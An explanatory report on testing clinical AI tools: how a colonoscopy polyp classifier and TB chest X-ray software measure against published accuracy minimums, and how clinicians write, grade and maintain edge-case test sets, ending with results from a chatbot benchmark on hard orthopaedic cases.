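The tool's sensitivity was 93%, which meets the European minimum for leaving polyps in place. Its specificity was 33%, far below the required 80%, and its NPV was 74%, below the American minimum of 90%. Doctors who followed the tool would have left 31 polyps in place, 8 of them adenomas. They would have avoided about 3 unnecessary removals for each adenoma left behind. The tool also failed the European minimum for resect and discard, with a specificity of 36% on small polyps from the whole bowel.

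The tool gave no prediction for another 33 small rectosigmoid polyps and missed one more. In practice, a doctor would remove these, so the researchers repeated the analysis as if the tool had labelled them adenomas. Specificity fell to 24%, because the tool had now correctly cleared 23 of about 95 harmless polyps instead of 23 of 69. NPV stayed at 74%, because the tool had cleared the same 31 polyps. The paper describes this as an analysis of all polyps, but the figures match the small rectosigmoid ones.

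Leaving out the unclassified polyps is consistent with the European minimum, which covers only high-confidence judgments. But a hospital that wants to know how much work the tool would save needs the 24% figure, which is the share of harmless polyps that would be left in place.

### Why other studies reported better results

Lagström and colleagues compare their results with earlier ones. The table also includes *Real-World Assessment of the Efficacy of Computer-Assisted Diagnosis in Colonoscopy* (Koh, Ng and colleagues, 2024), a study from Singapore that tested GI Genius on rectosigmoid polyps of all sizes.

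| Tool and who made the judgment | Sensitivity | Specificity | NPV | European floor for leaving in place | American floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI Genius alone, Denmark | 93% | 33% | 74% | Failed | Failed |
| GI Genius alone, Singapore | 87% | 65% | 80% | Failed | Failed |
| GI Genius alone, Italy | 82% | 93% | 98% | Failed | Passed |
| CAD-EYE alone | 82% | 89% | 87% | Failed | Failed |
| CAD-EYE with a doctor | not given | not given | 91% | not known | Passed |
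| EndoBRAIN with a doctor | 90% | 86% | 93% | Passed | Passed |

The Italian result met one minimum and missed the other because NPV depends on how many of the polyps are adenomas. Its three figures are consistent only if adenomas made up about 11% of the polyps, compared with 63% in Denmark. With 11% adenomas, the Danish sensitivity and specificity would also have given an NPV of about 97%. The large difference in NPV between the two studies is therefore almost no evidence of how well the tool worked.

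The same problem affects the American minimum in general. *ASGE Technology Committee systematic review and meta-analysis assessing the ASGE PIVI thresholds* (2015) pooled studies of doctors who judged polyps under narrow-band light, which makes blood vessels easier to see. The share of polyps that were adenomas ranged from 18% to 88% across those studies, with a median of 48.5%. The next table shows the NPV that two tools would have across that range.

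| Share of polyps that are adenomas | NPV of a tool exactly at the European floor | NPV of a tool with the Danish results |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 97% | 96% |
| 48.5% | 89% | 84% |
| 62.5% (as in Denmark) | 83% | 74% |
| 88% | 52% | 40% |

Both tools would meet the American minimum in the top row and miss it in the other rows. A hospital that uses this minimum should therefore first find out what share of its own small rectosigmoid polyps are adenomas.

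Specificity was 93% in Italy and 33% in Denmark, and a different mix of adenomas and harmless polyps can't by itself explain the gap. Errors in the reference standard, the pathologists' diagnoses, may have made the tool look somewhat worse than it is, but they can't have caused the failure. Pathologists sometimes misjudge very small polyps, for example because a polyp breaks up during removal and only normal tissue reaches the microscope. Houwen and colleagues assume an error rate of about 10%. If the pathologists in Denmark had been wrong about 18 of the 184 polyps, and all 18 were adenomas that the tool had correctly flagged, specificity would rise only to 45%. To reach 80%, the pathologists would have had to be wrong about 41 of the 46 false alarms.

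The definition of a harmless polyp doesn't explain it either. Sessile serrated lesions are flat growths that can become cancerous although they are not adenomas. The Danish researchers counted them as non-adenomas unless they already showed precancerous changes. In the whole bowel, the tool labelled 34 of the lesions without such changes as non-adenomas and 24 as adenomas. Those 24 counted as false alarms, which seems unfair because doctors often want these lesions removed, but excluding the whole group would lower the tool's specificity for all polyps from 36% to 25%.

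Lighting may have contributed, since the Danish study used only ordinary white light. *Performance of a novel computer‐aided diagnosis system* tested a different tool, WISE VISION, and reported an NPV for small polyps of 80% in white light and 90.9% with image enhancement.

The studies also differ in whether they tested the tool alone or a doctor using it. The European statement on AI is about doctors using the tool, so the Danish result for GI Genius alone doesn't show that a doctor using it would fail. But to pass, that doctor would have had to correct at least 33 of the 46 false alarms while wrongly overruling no more than 3 of the 107 correct flags, and a doctor that accurate would hardly need the tool. Doctors using EndoBRAIN reached a sensitivity of 90.4%, compared with 88.4% for standard visual inspection, a difference that could be due to chance.

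Results also depend on where a tool is tested. A 2022 review by Messmann and colleagues found only four trials in live colonoscopies. Tools met the thresholds in two trials and fell short in the other two, both of which were multicentre. One Japanese group's system met the thresholds in its first trial but not in its second, where the endoscopists were less experienced. Tests on stored material can also overstate a tool's performance. In *Polyp characterization using deep learning and a publicly accessible polyp video database*, an AI model reached an NPV of 95% on one stored test set and 90% on another. It missed one adenoma in each, and a second miss in the smaller set would have reduced the NPV to about 80%.

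Lagström and colleagues add that researchers may be more likely to publish good results than bad ones. None of these explanations accounts for a specificity of 33%, and the Singapore figure of 65% suggests that the drop wasn't limited to the Danish centres. Most likely, the tool's specificity varies a great deal from site to site. A hospital shouldn't rely on the Italian or the Danish figure before measuring its own.

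Polyps without a prediction were even more common in the Singapore study. GI Genius could not classify about a fifth of the growths it assessed, including all 16 cancers. The researchers left these unclassified growths out of the accuracy figures. The doctors recognised and sampled all 16 cancers, so no patient was harmed, but a doctor who took "no prediction" to mean "harmless" could have missed them.

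### Whether the polyp results changed practice

Few doctors had adopted the shortcuts before the AI tools arrived, so when a tool fails to meet the minimum, most carry on as before. In an international survey of 808 endoscopists cited by Houwen and colleagues, only 16% used resect and discard, and 54% worried about legal trouble if they did. But 52% already left harmless-looking small polyps in place, without waiting for AI to meet a minimum standard.

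The failures have influenced official advice. *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening* (Koh, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a vote by specialists from 12 countries and regions and a few from elsewhere. About 96% agreed that AI can help to describe polyps but is not ready to decide whether a doctor should remove them. The panel had seen conflicting results on NPV. It also cited a pooled analysis of ten studies that found no real difference with AI. Doctors could have left in place 58% of the polyps they judged harmless with AI and 55% without it.

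Meeting a minimum hasn't been enough to change practice either. By 2015, experts using narrow-band light had reached an average NPV of 93% without AI, which passed the American threshold. Seven years later, Messmann and colleagues still described uptake outside specialist centres as poor. About half of patients in one study would accept having small polyps left in place until their next colonoscopy. A hospital that wants to use a polyp tool this way needs a tool that meets the minimum, and it also needs its doctors, lawyers and patients to accept the practice.

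### The WHO minimum for tuberculosis screening

Tuberculosis (TB) is an airborne infection that usually affects the lungs. About 10.8 million people fell ill with it in 2023, and health services missed or failed to report about 2.7 million of them, according to *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025). Screening teams therefore search communities for people who don't know they have TB.

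AI software can help these teams by giving each chest X-ray a score, often from 0 to 100. People whose X-rays score above the cut-off give a sputum sample, which a laboratory tests for the bacteria. The score determines only who gets that test, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary laboratory test, while a miss can leave an infectious person untreated.

WHO first published target product profiles for tuberculosis (TB) screening tests in 2014, and researchers have since used a minimum of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. In 2021, WHO recommended AI reading of chest X-rays for TB screening in people aged 15 and over, although it rated the evidence as very uncertain and left the choice to each country. It did not require every product to show that it met the profile in every setting.

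WHO (2025), published in August, sets out new profiles for three types of screening test, for use in different settings. The profiles apply to any technology, so X-ray software and a breath test would face the same requirements if they did the same job. WHO based them on discussions with experts and on models of how accurate and how expensive new tests might be. The 90% and 70% figures come from the earlier profile, so a programme choosing software now should look up the type that matches its setting.

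WHO assesses finished products through prequalification, which is separate from its profiles and has its own technical specifications. Many health ministries and aid agencies rely on prequalification when they buy. A vendor's claim that a product "meets the WHO profile" therefore does not mean that WHO has checked or approved it.

### A field test in South Africa

Scott and colleagues tested version 7 of CAD4TB, one of these programs, on X-rays of 501 people with TB and 938 without, drawn from five community screening studies in South Africa. The reference standard was a molecular test of sputum, a laboratory culture of the bacteria, or both.

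| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Software, cut-off 5 | 90% | 45% |
| Software, cut-off 24 | 76% | 71% |
| Software, cut-off 50 (the developer's setting) | 62% | 90% |
| Expert, counting any abnormality | 86% | 50% |
| Expert, counting only signs of active TB | 71% | 64% |

The software did not meet both minimums at any cut-off. At the cut-off that reached 90% sensitivity, its specificity was 25 percentage points below the minimum. The expert human readers also fell short, and at about the same sensitivity their specificity was slightly lower than the software's (50% against 54%). A programme that rejected the software on these grounds and went back to human readers would not improve its accuracy.

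The developer's setting of 50 missed 38% of the people with TB, so it would be a poor choice here. In a national survey in Lesotho, the same version needed a cut-off of 9 to reach 90% sensitivity, and its specificity was similar to the South African figure. A team that installed the software and left the setting at 50 could miss many cases without knowing it.

The AUC also varied between groups. It was 0.76 in people with HIV and 0.85 in people without it. It was also lower in people over 55, people who had had TB before, and people without symptoms, who made up more than half of the TB cases in the study. A single cut-off therefore doesn't protect all groups equally. This matters especially for older people and people with HIV, who are more likely to die of TB if treatment comes late.

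### Cheaper screening that finds fewer cases

The researchers then compared two ways to screen 10,000 people, of whom 100 have TB. One gives everyone the sputum test, and the other gives it only to people the software flags.

| | Sputum test for everyone | Software first, cut-off 5 | Software first, cut-off 24 | Software first, cut-off 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputum tests | 10,000 | 5,545 | 2,987 | 1,082 |
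| TB cases found | 65 | 59 | 50 | 40 |
| People wrongly diagnosed with TB | 198 | 109 | 58 | 20 |
| Total cost | $305,338 | $220,036 | $145,636 | $89,086 |
| Cost per case found and treated | $4,698 | $3,745 | $2,940 | $2,207 |

Screening with the software first lowered the cost per case by 20% to 53%. It also spared many healthy people a wrong diagnosis and months of unnecessary treatment, because fewer of them took the sputum test, which can give false positives. But it missed 6 to 25 cases in addition to the 35 that the sputum test misses even when everyone takes it.

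Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to the money saved. If the programme can reach only these 10,000 people, using the software leaves more of them ill than testing everyone would. Testing everyone costs about $85,000 more than using cut-off 5 and finds 6 more cases, at about $14,000 per extra case. A country that can afford this may well choose to test everyone.

If the budget is fixed and many communities have had no screening, the software looks much better because the same money screens more people and finds more cases. If each method's cost per person stayed the same, the $305,338 would pay for sputum tests for 10,000 people and find 65 cases. With the software at cut-off 5, it would pay for screening almost 13,900 people and find about 82 cases. At cut-off 50, it would pay for screening more than 34,000 people and find about 137. The real gain would be smaller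 if these figures, which cover tests and treatment, leave out the cost of sending teams to more places.

Among 131 people with TB who had all the necessary tests, the software also flagged all 44 who were probably infectious at cut-off 5. This result may overstate how well it detects infectious people, because one sign of infectiousness was a lung cavity that experts had seen on the X-ray, which the software should find easily. The cost model leaves out the new infections that missed cases cause, so it probably makes the cheaper options look better than they are.

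A programme could still use the software despite its uneven performance. It could give the sputum test directly to everyone with HIV, the group for which the software works worst, and use the software for everyone else. This would save less money than using the software for everyone.

### Using a tool that misses its floor

The two cases differ most in what happens if nobody uses the tool.

| | Small polyps | TB on chest X-rays |
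|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the floor | Societies of the doctors who perform colonoscopies | WHO, for manufacturers and TB programmes |
| What it rests on | In Europe, a vote by experts who had seen a simulation of the results for patients | For the 2025 profiles, discussions with experts and models of accuracy and cost |
| What happens without the tool | Doctors remove nearly every polyp | Many people get no screening |
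| Main shortfall in the test | Too few harmless polyps cleared | Too many healthy people flagged |
| What followed | Experts advised against letting AI decide on removal | WHO's 2021 recommendation preceded the test, and the researchers still consider the software useful |

In both tests, the tool could reach the required sensitivity but fell short on specificity. The current routine for polyps is safe but wasteful, and a tool with low specificity prevents little of that waste while still leaving some adenomas behind. The Danish tool would have spared patients about 3 removals for each adenoma left in place, compared with about 5 at the European minimum in people with a positive stool test. A doctor who argued that 3 is enough, because small adenomas rarely become dangerous, would still have to persuade patients who could have had the polyp removed during the same examination.

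The case for accepting a less accurate TB tool is strongest where people might otherwise not be examined at all. The software is harder to justify in places that already give everyone the sputum test and can afford to continue.

Anyone who uses a tool that falls below a published minimum should be able to name the harm the minimum was meant to limit and show that this harm is smaller in their own setting. For example, a TB programme might accept 45% specificity because its laboratory has spare capacity. It would have a much weaker case for accepting 62% sensitivity because the developer had chosen that threshold.

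The programme should also write down its own lower minimum before it runs a test. It might require the software to find at least 55 of the 65 cases that universal testing would find and to cut the cost per case by at least 15%. On the South African figures, the software would pass at cut-off 5 but fail at cut-offs 24 and 50 because it would find too few cases, despite costing much less per case.

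## How clinicians choose and write edge cases

An average can hide a weakness like the tuberculosis software's poorer results in people with HIV. To find such weaknesses before adopting a tool, clinicians write edge cases, agree on the right answer to each, and run the tool on them. Starting with a list of reasons a case might be hard helps them see which kinds of cases are still missing.

### Ten reasons a case can be hard

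The examples are for the chest-pain clinic's triage tool.

| Why the case is hard | Example | What the tool should do |
|---|---|---|
| The disease is rare | A man with a torn aorta has a normal heart tracing | Flag the patient |
| A common disease looks unusual | A woman with diabetes is having a heart attack, but mainly complains of nausea | Flag the patient |
| The history contradicts the test | The patient blames a pulled muscle, but the tracing shows a heart attack | Flag the patient |
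| Data are missing or wrong | Someone has typed the patient's age as 7 instead of 70 | Ask staff to check the age |
| The patient's normal state is unusual | An old heart attack has left a tracing that always looks abnormal | Ask for an earlier tracing to compare |
| The image is poor or the equipment unfamiliar | A loose electrode makes the tracing noisy | Report that the tracing is unusable |
| The training data included few such patients | A pregnant woman has sudden chest pain and breathlessness | Flag the patient |
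| An obvious finding hides a second one | A man broke a rib in a fall, and a heart attack caused the fall | Flag the patient |
| The picture is alarming but harmless | A healthy athlete with a sore rib has a tracing that resembles a heart attack but hasn't changed in three years | Hold back |
| The request is outside the tool's purpose | A nurse enters a child's symptoms into a tool for adults | Decline and refer the child to the GP |

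Many cases fit more than one row, which is fine as long as every row has some cases. The right-hand column also needs variety, because if every case called for a flag, a tool that flagged everybody would pass.

Published case sets already include some of the less obvious kinds of edge cases. *MedFailBench* (Ozkan, 2026) leaves vital signs or laboratory values out of its prompts on purpose, so a safe tool has to detect that they are missing before recommending anything. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) includes one case whose history contradicts the image, and another with frightening symptoms whose harmless cause appears in the text.

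### Cases from memory and from incident records

The easiest source of edge cases is the clinicians' own experience. Each clinician lists patients whom they or a colleague misjudged or nearly misjudged, and notes the misleading detail. Sharma and colleagues accepted a case only if it had at least one feature that experienced doctors expected to mislead a model. People remember dramatic patients best, so the clinic should also search its incident reports, its complaints, and the records of patients who came back within a few days.

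Ilicki, Edman and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, show how to turn incident reports into cases. Swedish care providers must report events that seriously harmed a patient or could have done so. The researchers collected 146 reports about triage and health advice, then took four steps:

1. They removed 77 reports, for example because the information was too thin to judge how urgent the patient's problem was.
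2. They wrote up the other 69 in a fixed order: age and sex, main complaint, symptoms, duration, medical history, medicines.
3. They replaced medical terms with words a patient would use.
4. Three clinicians separately rated the urgency of each case, using the national triage guidelines, and discussed any differences until they agreed.

Five of the 69 cases were still unusable because the right answer depended on a detail the report lacked. In one, a woman had a cough and a heavy feeling in her chest, but the report didn't include how breathless she was. A clinic can keep a case like this by making "ask how breathless she is" the right answer.

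Ilicki and colleagues also left out extremely atypical patients because they wanted to study preventable errors. A clinic writing edge cases should include some of these patients, but it would be unfair to reject a tool for missing a single one, since few doctors would have recognised the problem either.

### Hazard analysis

Incident records contain only past failures, most of them human errors. Staff can use hazard analysis to find failures that haven't happened yet. They trace the patient's path from arrival to decision and list every way the tool could fail along it. They then rate each failure for severity and likelihood and write tests for the worst ones.

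The table below does this for the chest-pain tool, with invented failures and likelihoods. The scores come from a risk matrix in the *Core Information Standard*, published by England's National Health Service (NHS). They run from 1 to 5, where 3 is undesirable and 4 or 5 is unacceptable.

| How the tool could fail | Possible result | Severity | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software update changes the cut-off and nobody notices | Several deaths | Catastrophic | Low | 4 |
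| The tool clears a patient with a torn aorta because the tracing is normal | One death | Major | Low | 3 |
| The tool reads another patient's tracing | One death | Major | Very low | 2 |
| The tool flags a healthy athlete | A needless trip to hospital | Minor | High | 2 |

Missing a torn aorta should probably score higher. The matrix rates one death as major and several as catastrophic, and a tool that clears one patient with a torn aorta will probably clear the next similar patient too. If the clinic rates the failure as catastrophic, the score rises to 4.

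The last two rows have the same score, although one failure could kill someone and the other would waste an evening. The scores match because the deadlier failure was rated less likely, but that rating is a guess until someone has used the tool. A test case takes little effort to write, so the clinic should write one for every failure that could kill, whatever its score.

In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) recommend a similar ranking, with an optional third rating for how easily staff would notice the failure. They warn against treating any particular score as safe and note that hazard analyses are often incomplete and hard to reproduce. The NHS matrix, by contrast, labels scores as acceptable or unacceptable. This disagreement matters little for choosing test cases, because the clinic needs only the ranking.

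In England, two NHS standards cover this work for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, who must appoint a clinical safety officer and keep safety documents. DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use the software. Both standards date from 2009, and the current versions are from 2018.

According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies must "have regard to" the two standards, which is weaker than having to comply. An older NHS England guide for buyers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, calls them "legally required". Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to be binding, including on software suppliers.

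NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* announced the consultation on those future versions, which ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. NHS England plans to publish a response with its proposed revisions. Its focus groups had already named AI governance as a critical gap. A practice in England can therefore ask a vendor for its DCB0129 documents and write a test for each serious hazard in them, but it will have to add tests for many of the AI-specific failures itself.

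### Patterns in a tool's errors

Hazard analysis forms one stage of the audit that Liu and colleagues propose. The full audit has five:

1. Define what the tool is for, what effect it should have, and which outcomes must never happen.
2. Map the tool's place in patient care, then list and rank the possible failures.
3. Collect the documents, the test data and the results of earlier tests.
4. Test the tool by studying its errors, comparing groups of patients, and trying to make it fail.
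5. Decide whether to use the tool as it is, supervise it more closely, restrict it or withdraw it, and plan the next audit.

The audit is a proposal in a medical journal and has no legal force. The Australian and New Zealand college of radiologists has recommended that imaging departments appoint a radiologist who can carry out such audits regularly, although Liu and colleagues note concerns that few clinicians have the right training. A clinic can do most of the testing without seeing the tool's code if the vendor lets it submit its own cases and see the results.

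*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) describes such an audit of a tool that finds hip fractures on X-rays. On a test set of 400 images, the tool made 10 errors, and its AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. The team compared the tool's results by age, sex and type of fracture, and found nothing alarming.

A radiologist then looked at every error and noticed that abnormal bones came up too often among them. Some of these patients had Paget's disease, which deforms bone. The team searched all 400 images for abnormal bones and found six, three of which the tool had misread. Six images are too few for a reliable error rate, since the true figure could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%, but a hospital can use them to decide which cases to collect next.

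The audit also produced two kinds of case that a hospital might overlook. The first is an ordinary fracture imaged at another hospital. On images from Stanford, the tool's AUC was still 0.980, but its sensitivity at the original cut-off fell from 95.5% to 75%. A hospital should therefore include routine images from its own machines in its tests. The second is a hip with metal implants. The developers had excluded these hips, which made up 27% of the hip images in the original collection, so a hospital needs to check that the tool detects and rejects them.

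Comparing a tool's performance across patient groups works best when someone who knows how the condition is treated chooses the groups. Liu and colleagues describe a tool that looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.94 in patients with a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, and 0.77 in patients without one. The tool had partly learned to recognise the drain, so it performed worse in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. A comparison by age and sex would probably have missed this.

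### Changing one detail at a time

Clinicians can also take an existing case, change one detail, and see whether the answer changes. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) did this in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 39 scenarios, each in two forms, with and without findings such as blood results. They made 16 versions of each form by varying four details: the patient's race, the patient's gender, a remark that played down the symptoms, and an obstacle to getting care. This gave them 1,248 prompts.

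In borderline cases, the advice shifted in 32 of 240 answers when the prompt included the remark, and in 8 of 240 when it didn't. The researchers found no clear effect of race or gender, though the test was too small to rule out a modest one. A clinic that tests only one version of each case could easily miss an effect like the remark's.

Some changes to a case, such as the patient's race or the order of the sentences, should not affect the tool's answer. But if the clinic takes a case of muscle ache that the tool doesn't flag and adds that the pain began suddenly and moved to the back, the tool should start flagging it. A good set of cases includes both kinds of change, because a tool that always gives the same answer would pass every test of the first kind.

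The same method works for images. Liu and colleagues cite a COVID-19 tool that could be misled by the left and right markers on a chest X-ray and by the position of the patient's shoulders. With language models, testers should run each version several times, since the same prompt can produce different answers.

### A specimen case

The chest-pain clinic could write its torn-aorta case like this.

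| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Torn aorta with a normal heart tracing |
| Why it is hard | The disease is rare, and the tracing looks reassuring |
| Case | A 58-year-old man with high blood pressure arrives at 11 p.m. Ninety minutes ago he had sudden chest pain, which was severe from the first moment and then moved between his shoulder blades. It has eased to 3 out of 10. His heart tracing is normal. |
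| Right answer | Possible aortic dissection, which is an emergency until a scan rules it out. Three doctors reached this answer separately. |
| Required action | Flag the patient to go to hospital at once |
| Forbidden action | Leave the patient unflagged, or display any message that the pain is probably harmless |
| Severity | Catastrophic: the patient could die within hours, and the tool would probably repeat the error |
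| Variants | 16, from all combinations of man or woman; aged 58 or 38; "tearing pain" or "a bad ache"; with or without a partner who thinks it is a pulled muscle |
| Runs | Three for each variant, or 48 in all, if the tool's answers can vary |
| Matched harmless case | The same man has had an ache between his shoulder blades for three days, since he moved some furniture. It hurts when he twists. His tracing is normal, and the tool should not flag him. |
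| Pass rule | The tool must take the required action and avoid the forbidden one in all 48 runs. After a single failure, the clinic does not adopt the tool until the vendor has fixed the fault and the tool has passed new variants. The harmless case counts towards the false alarm rate. |

The required and forbidden actions need separate entries because a tool can do both at once. It might flag the man correctly and also display a reassuring sentence about his normal tracing, which could lead a busy GP to overrule the flag.

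The man's pain has eased, and half of the variants avoid the word "tearing", because a textbook description may be too easy. Ramaswamy and colleagues' torn aorta case described sudden, severe, tearing pain that spread to the back, and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 32 versions.

If a tool fails this case because its makers designed it to find only acute coronary syndrome (ACS), the clinic could still use it for that purpose, but GPs would have to check every unflagged patient for a torn aorta themselves. The clinic should write that into the tool's task before anyone relies on it.

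### Which cases allow no failure

Hospitals already treat a few events, such as surgery on the wrong limb, as ones that must never happen. Liu and colleagues suggest that auditors define similar events for an AI tool. The tool should have to pass a case every time if an error could kill or permanently injure someone, competent clinicians agree on the answer, and nobody later in the process would reliably catch the mistake. For other cases, the clinic can set a minimum pass rate, such as leaving at least 17 of 20 harmless cases unflagged.

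The choice of edge cases can decide whether a tool passes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about breathing problems and reported results for the high-risk questions separately. Severe under-triage means advice far less urgent than it should have been.

| Model | Answers with the right or an acceptable urgency, all questions | Severe under-triage, 50 high-risk answers |
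|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.7% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.0% | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 75.3% | 5 |

A clinic that required 85% overall would accept ChatGPT-5.5, but one that allowed no severe errors on high-risk questions would reject all three models. The strict rule makes sense for a tool that advises patients at home, where nobody checks the answer. If a GP sees every patient anyway, a very low rate of such errors might be acceptable.

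Clinics should keep the list of no-failure cases short. Ozkan grades errors from 1 (awkward wording) to 5 (unsafe advice or false reassurance), and 37 of the 44 cases in *MedFailBench* are at level 4 or 5. Suppose a tool has a 98% chance of passing each of those 37 cases, independently of the others. It would pass all of them only about 47% of the time, so a clinic that made every one a no-failure case would reject a good tool more often than not. With only five no-failure cases, the tool would pass all of them about 90% of the time.

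Borderline cases should never be on the list. When doctors could reasonably choose either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted both. (They use "edge case" only for these borderline scenarios, which is narrower than the meaning here.)

### Keeping the set useful

One person's cases reflect that person's training and worries. One doctor reviewed all the cases in *MedFailBench*, which Ozkan lists as a limitation and plans to correct. Sharma and colleagues had 19 physicians review every case, though most were orthopaedic specialists. The chest-pain clinic would do better with a smaller, more varied group, such as two GPs, a triage nurse, an emergency physician and whoever handles complaints.

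Each member of the group should write down what they think the right answer is before the group discusses the case. If they disagree, they can add the missing detail, accept two answers, or drop the case. Agreement is weaker evidence when the reviewers already think alike. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Morbidity and Mortality* that two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications of AI errors, but the reviewers' initials match those of two of the paper's authors, and the classifications covered only five cases.

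Developers who see the test cases can tune a tool to pass them, even unintentionally. Sharma and colleagues published only 4 of their 32 cases, but they ran all 32 through the companies' public chat services, so the developers' systems received the 28 withheld cases too. A clinic has the same problem whenever a vendor hosts the tool. The clinic can bar the vendor by contract from using test cases for development, and it can save some cases for the final test. It can still tell the vendor which kinds of case it will use.

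The set of edge cases should grow after every incident. Mui and colleagues propose that hospitals review AI errors the way surgeons review deaths and complications, in a meeting held to find causes without blaming anyone. Their report form includes a field for the "expected safe output", meaning what the tool should have produced. That entry becomes the required action in a new test case, the observed failure becomes the forbidden action, and the potential harm determines the severity.

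One illustrative case involves methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients take once a week and that can kill if taken daily. A pill bottle from elsewhere listed a daily dose, and the AI tool accepted it. The proposed remedies include an automatic check of how often the patient takes the drug. A hospital that installs this check should test it with the original case and a few new ones, such as a bottle with no frequency on it, to find out whether the vendor has fixed the problem or only that one example.

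Old cases remain useful because an update can bring back an error the vendor had fixed. The clinic should rerun the whole set after each update and remove a case only when medical guidance has changed the right answer.

### What a hand-picked set can miss

Clinicians can only write cases for failures they can imagine. The hip fracture team listed possible failures and chose its groups in advance, but only noticed the problem with abnormal bones after studying the errors. A clinic should therefore also run the tool on a random sample of its ordinary patients and look closely at every mistake.

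Cases that are hard for people may be easy for a machine, and the reverse. Besides the abnormal bones, the hip tool missed a badly displaced fracture that a doctor would easily see. ChatGPT Health handled the textbook torn aorta perfectly, but recommended too little urgency for a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 versions. A doctor would probably have considered the aorta the harder case. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the model answer with a single letter, which may have contributed to the asthma result, so a clinic should present its cases in the form its staff will use.

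Even specialists in AI errors can misjudge which cases are difficult for AI. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that AI, unlike a radiologist, does not stop searching after it finds one abnormality. Sharma and colleagues found in 2026 that general-purpose chatbots often reported one injury on an X-ray and missed another. Both may be right, because Liu and colleagues had specialised image software in mind. A clinic should still test any tool that reads images for missed second findings, and include some easy cases in every test set.

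A hand-picked set also can't show how often a tool fails in practice. If the chest-pain tool fails 6 of 20 edge cases, its error rate among the clinic's patients could still be far below 30%, since most patients are unlike those in the edge cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their failure rates as everyday error rates.

Building a test set from past errors can also bias comparisons. Suppose two equally good tools assess the same 1,000 patients and each misjudges 50, with unrelated errors. If the clinic tests both tools on the 50 patients the first one got wrong, the first will score 0% and the second about 95%. The same bias would affect a comparison between a tool and triage nurses on the Swedish incident cases, which were included because telephone triage went wrong. To compare two tools fairly, or to measure how often either one fails, the clinic needs an unselected series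 of consecutive patients.

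## What tests on edge cases have found

Tests on difficult cases have produced very different scores. In one, graders passed only 21% of the answers from public chatbots. In another, a Swedish symptom checker gave the right advice in 91% of trials. The tests differed in their tools, cases and marking, and a clinic needs to look at all three before using such a score in a decision.

### Seven chatbots on 32 hard cases

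*ClinEdge*, from October 2026, is the harshest of these tests. Sharma and colleagues, led by an orthopaedic surgeon, selected 32 real patients, each with a likely trap for a model, such as an easily missed second fracture or an old implant that determines which operation is possible. All but one case included an image, usually an X-ray. The team put each case once to seven public chat services at their highest reasoning settings, for 224 evaluations in total.

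The reference standard was what had happened to the patient, including what surgeons found when they operated and which treatment worked. For the 21 open questions, the surgeon passed an answer if acting on it would have been acceptable care. For the 11 multiple-choice questions, a system had to choose the right option and read the image correctly. Nineteen physicians then reviewed every grade.

Only 47 of the 224 passed, or 21.0% (95% interval 16.2–26.8%).

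| System | Cases passed, out of 32 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot (Think Deeper) | 8 | 25.0% |
| Sarvam 105B | 8 | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 7 | 21.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 21.9% |
| Perplexity Sonar 2 | 7 | 21.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 5 | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek Vision | 5 | 15.6% |

The ranking of the systems means little, because a gap of three cases could easily be chance. Four of Perplexity's runs broke down for technical reasons but still count in its total. It passed 7 of the 28 cases it completed, which is also 25%. Results varied much more between cases than between systems. All seven systems failed the same eleven cases, and there was only one case that all seven passed.

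### The kinds of error

Sharma and colleagues sort the errors into five families.

| Family | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Reading the image | Reporting one fracture and missing the second |
| Getting from findings to a plan | Recommending surgery for a patient who needs conservative care |
| Combining the image with the history | Reading the image so that it fits a false story |
| Consistency | Giving different diagnoses for the same case on different dates |
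| Question format | Passing a case as an open question and failing it as multiple choice, or the reverse |

One published case involved a 73-year-old woman whose knee was painful and swollen after a fall, three years after a knee replacement. All seven systems failed. Most diagnosed a fracture around the implant, but from the same X-ray, some placed it in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone. Two recommended replacing the knee again, which the grader considered quite unnecessary.

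None of the failing answers expressed doubt or asked for a better image, so a doctor couldn't have used their tone to decide which answers to check.

Two of the cases were controls. In the case whose history contradicts the image, all seven systems chose the correct option, but three had misread the image, so marking only the chosen option would have given a score of 100% instead of 57%. In the case with frightening symptoms and a harmless cause, six of the seven systems recommended tests for a serious disease. One harmless case can't show that the systems generally overtreat, but the graders saw the same tendency in other cases. For example, five systems chose a more extensive operation than a man with a broken pelvis needed.

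### What a score of 21% is worth to a clinic

No doctors took the same test, so it is unknown whether the chatbots did worse than doctors would have. Sharma and colleagues say a surgical trainee should be able to handle the material, but they have not yet checked this. They plan a comparison with physicians for the next version.

Some of the cases may include too little information for anyone to make a diagnosis. One provides only an X-ray and a note that a 25-year-old had a traffic accident two days ago. The doctors who treated these patients could examine them, order more scans and, in some cases, see the injury during surgery. A clinic can avoid this difference in information in its own tests by giving a few of its doctors the same cases under the same conditions as the tool.

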